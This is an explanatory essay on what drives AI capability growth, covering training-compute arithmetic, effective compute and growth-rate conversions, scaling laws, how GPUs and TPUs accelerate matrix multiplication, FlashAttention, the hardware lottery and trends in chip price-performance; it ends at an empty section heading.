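# Specialised hardware, parallel training and efficiency gains as drivers of AI capability growth

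## The quantities behind a forecast of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved since the early 2010s largely because developers trained them with more computation. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. Developers achieved this by buying faster chips, running more of them in parallel and training for longer. Meanwhile, researchers found methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Many forecasts of rapid progress assume that all of these trends will continue and that their effects will multiply. Checking such a forecast requires a few units, one equation and some care with growth rates.

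### How a network learns

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. To process a text, the software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a computation called the forward pass, it multiplies each list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to the result, and repeats this with new matrices through many layers until it has a probability for every token that might come next.

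In training, the software then compares its probabilities with the token that follows and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A backward pass works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the software shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch of text. The first transformer, the 2017 network design from which today's language models descend, went through this loop 300,000 times with about 25,000 tokens each time, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The weights stay fixed after training. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, needs only the forward pass.

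Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. Passing a list of 1,000 numbers through a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, while the simple function applied afterwards runs once on each of the 1,000 results. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the operations and running time of one layer of BERT, an early Google language model, on Nvidia V100 chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went to steps that do almost no arithmetic and mostly move numbers to and from memory. Reorganising this data movement made the layer run 1.3 times as fast.

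Chips spend more of their time calculating, and less moving data, when the matrices they multiply are large. Doubling the sides of two square matrices increases the arithmetic of multiplying them eightfold but the data to be moved only fourfold. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives this as a large part of the reason the field settled on designs in which matrix multiplication dominates.

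### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, so readers have to infer the meaning from context. Chips often fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction. Chip makers usually count this as two FLOP, as does Epoch AI, but some measuring tools count it as one, which leaves an estimate off by a factor of two.

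For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs 4. At each layer it has to find how the loss depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each of those calculations costs as much as the forward pass did. Hence the rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

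Inference takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the count includes just the parameters each token uses. This rule leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. The compute for attention rises with the length of the passage. According to How To Scale Your Model, it exceeds the compute for the rest of the model at around 64,000 tokens in a network that represents each token by about 8,000 numbers.

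The other way to count starts from the hardware. It matters more to a forecaster, because its terms are things that companies buy and build. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives it in this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and computation, and Epoch AI notes in its data on AI chips that AI developers have moved to them over time. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, but its data sheet lists 1.98×10^15. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that the higher figure applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. Using it in the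 equation for an ordinary run doubles the answer.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. Part of the loss comes from the memory traffic that Ivanov and colleagues measured, and part comes from chips waiting for one another's results over the network. Some published figures fall outside this range, such as 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

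Now take an invented run. A company uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (about one H100), at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP

A forecaster can check this estimate by applying the rule of thumb to the model's size and training data. If the model has 200 billion parameters, 3.1×10^25 FLOP is enough to train it on about 26 trillion tokens. If the company had reported only 5 trillion, training would have taken 6×10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 8%. A forecaster who got that result should suspect that one of the inputs is wrong.

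Real training runs have used both less and more compute than the invented one. GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An analyst in the same article equates one H100 to about three A100s. With that ratio and 30–40% utilisation, the identity gives 2.0 to 2.7×10^25 FLOP. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, about sixteen times the compute of the invented run.

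Estimates of training compute are often rough. Epoch AI grades its own as good to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, and gives GPT-4 as an example of the loosest grade. Frontier training compute has grown so fast that a factor of 3 amounts to only about eight months of growth. A factor of 31 amounts to a little over two years, which is a serious error in a five-year forecast.

The identity covers one training run, but a company's total use of computation is much larger because it includes experiments, synthetic data and inference for customers. This difference has recently become more important. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Those models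 rank below Grok 4 by raw training compute, which doesn't account for better methods.

### Efficiency gain and effective compute

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method, or better data, cuts the training compute needed for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain of a new method over an old one as f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with compute C. Because f(C) depends on C, the gain can differ between small runs and large ones.

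Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If methods have improved threefold since that date, the invented run of 3.1×10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9.3×10^25 FLOP, which is how much compute a developer using the old methods would have needed to match it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early use of the idea. It combined a 300,000-fold rise in raw compute between 2012 and 2018 with a gain in efficiency to reach a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which implies a 25-fold efficiency gain.

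A large figure for effective compute is hypothetical, because nobody ran the methods of 2012 at 7.5 million times their original scale. It also depends on how performance is measured. A method might cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three, and the compute needed to reach a given score on a programming test by some other factor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists the need to pick one measure among the reasons why effective compute is harder to determine than raw compute.

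*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept of effective compute but describes its limits. An innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two in a small model and ten in a very large one, a difference that a single number cannot represent. New methods may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new ones possible. Effective compute also treats all operations as interchangeable, but some training steps depend on earlier ones, so using ten times as many chips cannot always replace training for ten times as long.

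### Growth rates and how to convert them

Training compute is the product of chip numbers, chip speed, utilisation and training time, so the growth rates of these terms multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Total training compute has grown by 5× a year, so the other three terms must together account for the remaining 3.6×.

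Efficiency gains also multiply the growth in raw compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8× a year. If raw compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 14× a year. A common mistake is to add the two factors, which gives 7.8×.

Sources state growth in three different units, and a reader has to move between them. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then:

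doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

orders of magnitude per year = log10 g

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. For g = 2.5, the first formula gives 12 × 0.301 / 0.398, or about 9 months. The table applies both formulas to rates that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 and shows the total change if each rate held for five years.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM per year | Factor over five years |
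|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 98 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,100 |

The growth rate of effective compute, in doublings per year, is the sum of the rates for training compute and efficiency. Training compute that grows 5× a year doubles 2.3 times a year, or once every 5.2 months. Halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months adds 1.5 doublings a year. The total is 3.8, so effective compute doubles about every 3.1 months. Doubling times cannot be added or averaged this way. The average of 5.2 and 8 months is 6.6 months, which implies less than half the actual growth rate.

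Small differences in a yearly growth factor become large over several years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the lower rate and about 7,800-fold at the higher one.

### Scaling laws

None of this yet says what the extra compute buys. Researchers answer that, at least for loss, with a scaling law: a formula, fitted to measured training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

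L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are fitted positive constants. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. On a graph with logarithmic axes, it falls along a straight line whose steepness is α.

If α is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which is a cut of about 21%. Another factor of ten cuts the remaining reducible error by about 21% again. Doubling the compute cuts the reducible error by less than 7%, and halving the error requires 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute.

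Forecasts express compute growth in multiples because equal steps down the loss curve require equal ratios of compute. An extra 10^25 FLOP doubles the budget of a 10^25 FLOP run but adds only 2% to a run the size of Grok 4, which would barely change the loss. A tenfold efficiency gain has the same effect as ten times as many chips, provided the gain holds at the scale in question.

The floor has a considerable effect on forecasts of loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company does not know the floor's value. On OpenAI's test data, which is internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. For a model with a loss of 0.90, again with α at 0.1, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 0.82 if the floor is 0.5, but only to 0.86 if the floor is 0.7. Pachocki expects smaller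 reductions in loss near the floor to correspond to larger gains in ability. He also points out that step-by-step reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering this loss, so a forecast of loss is only part of a forecast of capability.

A scaling law is also a local fit. Its slope differs between experimental settings, and it usually describes runs with a good balance between model size and data. A model with too many parameters for its data has a higher loss than the curve predicts. Some departures from this balance are still predictable. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the balance calls for, because a small model takes less compute to run, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found nearly the same slope for such runs.

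A forecaster can follow the order of the equations, first estimating how fast a single chip is and how much faster it can get, and then how many chips can usefully train one model at the same time. Factories, electricity and money limit the supply of chips, so the forecaster estimates that next. Together, these estimates give the growth of raw training compute. Adjusting for efficiency gives effective compute, and a separate, less certain step converts effective compute into capability. The forecast is complete only after these steps, and the forecaster can then test it, including the possibility that AI itself speeds up the work on chips and methods.

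## How GPUs and TPUs speed up neural networks

A chip's peak speed depends largely on how much of its area does arithmetic. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, uses much of its area for other things. Programs such as web browsers run varied instructions, and which instruction comes next often depends on the result of the last. To make such programs run quickly, designers add circuits that guess the next instruction, circuits that reorder instructions while some wait for data, and caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data.

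These circuits do little to speed up a neural network, because programmers know every step of a matrix multiplication in advance. Most of the steps are also independent of one another, so all million multiplications for the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix described earlier could happen at once. A CPU with a few dozen cores does them in small groups, one after another.

Memory causes further delay. The cells of a computer's main memory take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A processor that fetched new numbers for every multiplication would spend most of its time waiting. Specialised chips therefore do many more operations at once and use each number many times after fetching it.

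### Many simple cores

Engineers developed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for many pixels. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 132 processing blocks, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model. Each block contains 128 simple cores, for a total of 16,896.

The cores work in groups of 32. A scheduler sends one instruction to the whole group and each core applies it to a different number, so 32 cores share one set of control circuits. This is inefficient when a program branches. If half the numbers in a group need one calculation and half need another, the group has to run both in turn, with 16 cores idle each time. Matrix multiplication avoids this problem because it has no such branches. A GPU also keeps thousands of groups in progress, so the scheduler can switch to another group when one is waiting for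 data.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng measured how much a GPU sped up training for an early kind of neural network. They trained networks of several sizes on patches of photographs, using a computer's two-core CPU and its 240-core Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card. For a network with about 590,000 weights, training on a million examples took 497 seconds on the CPU and 39 on the GPU, a 12.9-fold speedup. With 45 million weights, the CPU needed 35 hours and the GPU 29 minutes, a 72.6-fold speedup.

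Much of that increase came from the CPU slowing down. Its time per weight more than tripled between the smallest network and the largest, while the GPU's fell by about 40%. The GPU was only about 10 times as fast as the CPU on networks made of many small matrices. Copying data to the card could also cancel the gain. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that time was spent on calculation. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card during training.

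Three years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). It was too large for the 3 GB memory of one Nvidia GTX 580, a video-game card, so they put half of it on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, their entry's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks; a single network had an error rate of about 18%. The result shows that two consumer cards made it practical to train a network of this size, but not how much of the improvement came from the hardware, because they did not train the same network on CPUs.

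### Matrix units and the TPU's grid

A simple core still needs an instruction for every multiplication and has to read the inputs from local storage each time. With the V100 in 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. The H100's simple cores can perform roughly 6×10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, and its tensor cores 9.9×10^14 with 16-bit numbers. Part of that sixteenfold difference comes from the shorter number format. The simple cores handle the remaining work, such as the function applied after each matrix multiplication.

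Google built its first tensor processing unit (TPU) around one very large matrix unit. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this unit, which has 65,536 multipliers in a 256-by-256 grid called a systolic array. Each cell in the grid holds one weight. On every clock cycle, a cell multiplies an input by its weight and adds the total from the cell above. It then passes the new total to the cell below and the input to the cell on its right.

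For example, a two-by-two grid can multiply an input matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) by a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The weights sit in the grid in the same arrangement as in their matrix. The first column of the input, 5 and then 7, enters the top row of cells. The second column, 6 and then 8, enters the bottom row one tick later, so that its products are added to the right running totals.

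| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = 23 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = 31 | 10 + 6×4 = 34 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = 46 |

The bottom cells output the product, whose rows are (23, 34) and (31, 46). The grid did eight multiplications but read each input and each weight only once. A 256-by-256 grid uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it once. This saves energy as well as time, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic.

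In the small example the cells were idle half the time because numbers need several ticks to reach the far corner. An n-by-n grid takes B + 2n − 2 ticks to process B rows of input, and each cell works during B of them. With n = 256, the cells are busy 33% of the time for 256 rows and 95% for 10,000. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains that this start-up delay occurs only once if new inputs and weights follow without a break.

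A larger grid can be slower. One of Google's networks used 600-by-600 matrices of weights, which the 256-by-256 grid loads in nine blocks, taking 18 microseconds in total. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512-by-512 grid would need only four blocks but take 32 microseconds, because each block would take four times as long and most of the cells would hold no useful weight.

### The first TPU against the chips of 2015

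Google started the TPU project after a projection in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The first chip was in service 15 months later. It could run trained models but not train new ones, and it calculated with 8-bit integers. Control circuits took up just 2% of its area.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. They compared it with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google's data centres were using in 2015. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU. These ratios fall to 34 and 16 when the host server's power is included.

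Google made these measurements of its own chip, and the comparison favoured the TPU because the CPU ran the networks with floating-point numbers. The engineers estimated that using 8-bit code for every network on the CPU would have reduced the TPU's advantage in work per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The TPU's speed advantage also varied widely around the average. On one image-recognition network it was 71 times as fast as the CPU. On one long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time, it was only 1.2 times as fast as the CPU and no faster than the GPU.

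### Testing whether computation or memory sets the limit

Memory explains much of this difference. A task can't finish until the chip has done all the arithmetic and moved all the data. If the chip does both at the same time, then:

time ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move to or from its main memory per second, about 3.35×10^12 for the H100. If the chip can't overlap computation with memory transfers at all, the total time is the sum of the time each takes, which is at most twice the longer of the two.

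In training, 8,192 tokens might pass together through a layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights, stored as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. That takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1×10^12, operations, which an H100 at peak speed performs in 1.1 milliseconds. The weights, inputs and outputs come to 4.0×10^8 bytes, which take 0.12 milliseconds to move. Because the computation takes longer than moving the data, faster memory would not speed up this layer.

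When a model writes an answer for one user, the same layer processes a single token at a time. The arithmetic shrinks to 1.3×10^8 operations, which take 0.14 microseconds. But the chip still has to read all the weights, which are 1.3×10^8 bytes, and that takes 40 microseconds. Reading from memory therefore limits the speed, and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak.

The crossover comes where the operations per byte equal the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. For a large layer with 16-bit weights, the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens that pass through it together. An H100 therefore needs a batch of about 300 tokens. The figure varies considerably between chips:

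| Chip | Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | 4.6×10^14 | 2.8×10^12 | 164 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25×10^15 | 8.0×10^12 | 281 |
| Nvidia H100 | 9.9×10^14 | 3.35×10^12 | 296 |
| Google TPU v6e | 9.2×10^14 | 1.6×10^12 | 575 |

A chip's performance depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its peak speed. The TPU v6e has nearly the same peak speed as the H100 but less than half the bandwidth, so it would take about twice as long on a task limited by memory bandwidth.

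Training usually processes enough tokens at once that the large matrix multiplications are limited by how fast the chips can compute. Inference often processes too few, so it is limited by how fast the chips can read the model's weights from memory. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters, or 400 GB of 16-bit weights, on 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has to read 12.5 GB for every new token, which takes around 10 milliseconds regardless of how fast it can multiply. Companies therefore process requests from many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them.

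The test can be checked against the first TPU. The kind of network it ran most had no recurrence and no image layers, and one such network performed 200 multiply-and-add pairs for each byte of weights. With a bandwidth of 3.4×10^10 bytes per second, the formula allows at most 13.6 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion, on a chip with a peak of 92 trillion. Using a model of the chip, they estimated that quadrupling the memory bandwidth would make it three times as fast on average, while quadrupling the clock speed would make little difference.

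### FlashAttention: new code on the same chip

Engineers can also get around a memory limit by rewriting the software, as they did for attention. Attention compares the tokens in a passage with one another, producing an N-by-N table of scores for N tokens. A function called softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and a second matrix multiplication uses these weights to combine information from the tokens. Standard code wrote the whole table to the GPU's main memory after each stage and read it back for the next.

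*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reorganises the attention calculation so that the full table never reaches main memory. It splits the input into blocks that fit in the GPU's small on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast as main memory, and carries out all the stages on one block before moving to the next.

Softmax makes attention difficult to compute in blocks, because each weight depends on the whole row of scores. The function replaces each score s with e^(s − m), where m is the largest score in the row, and divides by the sum of these terms. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and corrects them as blocks arrive. Suppose the first block contains the scores 2 and 1. The maximum is 2 and the sum is 1 + e^(−1), or 1.368. The next block contains only a 4, so the maximum becomes 4. The code multiplies the old sum by e^(2 − 4), which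 gives 0.185, and adds 1 for the new score. The total, 1.185, is the same as the sum computed over the full row. FlashAttention corrects the partial output in the same way, so the final result matches standard attention apart from rounding.

For the backward pass, the code recalculates the table instead of storing it. In a benchmark with GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on one Nvidia A100, this increased the arithmetic by 13%. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time of attention fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. By the test from the previous section, memory traffic accounts for most of the original time, since moving 40.3 GB at the A100's 1.5×10^12 bytes per second takes 27 milliseconds.

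The benefit for a whole training run is smaller and depends on the baseline. On eight A100s, Dao and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for a widely used implementation from the company Hugging Face and 4.7 days for Nvidia's more carefully tuned Megatron-LM. The gain over good existing code was therefore about 1.7×. All three models predicted text equally well. Training BERT, which worked on shorter passages, took only 13% less time than with Nvidia's record-setting code.

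A gain of this kind belongs under utilisation in the equation for training compute, because the software does the same useful work in less time. A forecaster who also counts it as an efficiency gain counts it twice. The classification is less clear when developers use the saved time for something new. For example, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small in 3.6 days on passages four times as long as those used with Megatron-LM. This was still faster than Megatron-LM on the shorter passages, and the resulting model predicted text better.

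Such code needs rewriting as chips change. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, doubled the speed of the tensor cores, but the units that calculate exponentials improved less. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), softmax and moving data within the chip then became the bottleneck for attention. FlashAttention-4, written for these chips, replaces the hardware's exponential function with polynomial approximations and skips some of the corrections to the running maximum. Without such changes, attention would have sped up much less than the tensor cores did.

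### The choice between a GPU and a narrower chip

GPUs and TPUs have become more alike since 2015. Nvidia's chips now get most of their speed from matrix units, and Google's TPUs can both train and run models. Amazon's Trainium, like the TPU, multiplies matrices on a systolic array. The choice between these chips now depends on how much flexibility a buyer needs and who pays for the design.

GPUs have an advantage in software because CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has a large stock of existing code, and new methods usually run on GPUs first. Researchers can also write their own code for the GPU's simple cores when they want to try unusual operations. A TPU has fewer control circuits for each multiplier, which makes it efficient on regular work but limits its ability to run calculations whose pattern depends on the data. On regular work, TPUs come closer to their advertised speed, reaching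 about 95% of peak in normal use, compared with 80–85% for the H100 and B200 GPUs, according to *How To Scale Your Model*.

A very large buyer can save money by using its own, more specialised chips. An H100 sold for about $34,000, including Nvidia's profit. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google pays supply partners such as Broadcom for its TPUs, which avoids Nvidia's margin. But Google also has to pay for the design. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the most advanced designs probably cost more today. At a hypothetical saving of $5,000 per chip, a company would recover the cost of an $80 million design after 16,000 chips. Google and Amazon need far more than that, but a university would need too few to recover the cost. By late 2025 Nvidia still supplied over 66% of AI computing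 capacity, with Google second by number of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google has since begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic.

The main risk is that models change during a chip's life. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip is published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Designing the chip takes another two to three years before release, so engineers have to guess what models will need six or seven years ahead. In 2016, LSTMs made up 29% of the work on Google's TPUs, and transformers did not yet exist. The TPU's basic design survived the shift to transformers because they also consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

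### The hardware lottery

Hardware may help explain that survival. Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poorly suited to large matrix multiplications, and deep networks gained wide acceptance only after researchers began to use GPUs made for games.

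Specialised chips could make the effect stronger. Hooker cites the experience of two Google researchers with capsule networks, a design meant to fix weaknesses in how image-recognition networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. The chips put the idea at a disadvantage, but capsule networks might have failed on other hardware too, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

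The transformer's victory over recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, is a more important case. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each token:

new state = f(A × old state + B × token)

A recurrent network calculates each state by applying weight matrices and a simple function to the previous state and the current token, so the chip must calculate the states in order. In a transformer layer, no token's output depends on another token's output from the same layer. The whole text is available during training, so the layer can process all the tokens at once. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, gave this as a reason for abandoning recurrence.

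The compute-or-memory test gives a sense of the difference. Take a text of 4,096 tokens and the earlier layer of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. If an H100 has to read the weights again at each step, a recurrent network needs 4,096 steps of 40 microseconds, or 164 milliseconds. A transformer does the same number of operations in one matrix multiplication that takes 0.55 milliseconds, about 300 times less. (This leaves out attention, which adds work for the transformer.)

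That ratio overstates the advantage in practice. Developers can train a recurrent network on 300 texts in parallel, so the chip processes 300 tokens each time it reads the weights and gets close to its peak speed. Each pass would still take at least 164 milliseconds, and longer texts would make it slower. The first TPU's results are only loosely consistent with this explanation. Two LSTMs reached 3.7 and 2.8 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 92 trillion, but two networks without recurrence reached only 12.3 and 9.7 trillion. All of these figures are for inference rather than training.

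The transformer also has an advantage that does not depend on the chip. Attention gives each token direct access to every earlier one, whereas a recurrent network has to compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The transformer also does better in experiments that compare the designs at equal training compute, so parallel speed cannot fully explain its success. The hardware lottery still affects these comparisons somewhat, because researchers have spent years refining the design that ran fastest on their chips. Some researchers have gone back to recurrence in a form that suits GPUs. Mamba, a 2023 design, uses an update simple enough for a chip to calculate many steps in parallel.

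Hooker's argument therefore explains part of the transformer's success. It also matters for forecasts, because gains from chips and gains from methods are not fully independent. A method's value depends on how well current chips run it. Dao and colleagues point out that many approximate forms of attention needed far fewer operations than the exact form but ran no faster, and few developers adopted them. If a new method halves the operations but lowers utilisation from 40% to 20%, training takes just as long.

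## How fast AI chips improve and how much room is left

A forecast of training compute needs a growth rate for chips, and published rates range from about 8% to 90% a year. Most of the difference comes from what people measure. For a company with a fixed budget, speed per dollar matters most because it determines how many operations the company can buy. If electricity is the constraint, speed per watt matters more. Speed per chip, which chip makers advertise, can rise simply because the maker sells a larger and more expensive package.

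### One pair of chips, three growth rates

Nvidia released the P100 in 2016 and began selling the GB300 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at about 5.5 times the price, after adjusting for inflation. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar.

Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. This is meant to keep chips from scoring higher just because they use shorter numbers. For example, a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones has the same score in both formats.

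For the GB300 this correction is incomplete. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, list the speeds of the B300, the GPU inside the GB300. It performs 4.5×10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1.4×10^16 with 4-bit numbers. Halving the bits therefore makes it 3.1 times as fast, and its score in bit-operations is 1.56 times as high at 4 bits as at 8. Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed, because the 8-bit speed falls well short of a 200-fold gain over the P100. On that reading, the same two chips give three growth rates:

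| What counts as performance | Gain from P100 to GB300 | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 800× | 150× | 74% |
| Bit-operations | 200× | 37× | 49% |
| 16-bit operations | 130× | 24× | 42% |

The bottom row applies to developers who train with 16-bit numbers, and the top row applies only to those who used 16-bit numbers in 2016 and can use 4-bit numbers for everything today.

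### The longer record

Studies that cover many chips disagree for similar reasons. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that speed per dollar, measured with 32-bit numbers, doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. For the GPUs that machine learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that some of this improvement came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time.

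Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year, not counting the additional gain from matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues included that gain and found growth of 62% a year for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study used the 32-bit speed for older chips. Both rates are correct, but the higher one includes the introduction of matrix units and the move from 32-bit to 16-bit, which Nvidia can't repeat.

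"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, predicts even faster improvement. The original version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it covers only a few recent chip generations and compares 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones.

| Measure | Chips | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip, without matrix units (Rahman) | AI chips up to 2024 | 36% |
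| 16-bit speed per chip, with matrix units (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% |
| 16-bit speed per watt (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year | 55% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 41% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar (Epoch AI) | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 8% |

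The memory bandwidth that a dollar buys (last row) grows by 8% a year and so takes about nine years to double. As a result, inference for a few users at a time gets cheaper only slowly. But the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth doesn't widen with every chip. From the H100 to the B200, Nvidia increased bandwidth by at least as large a factor as 16-bit speed.

### What buyers have got for their money since 2023

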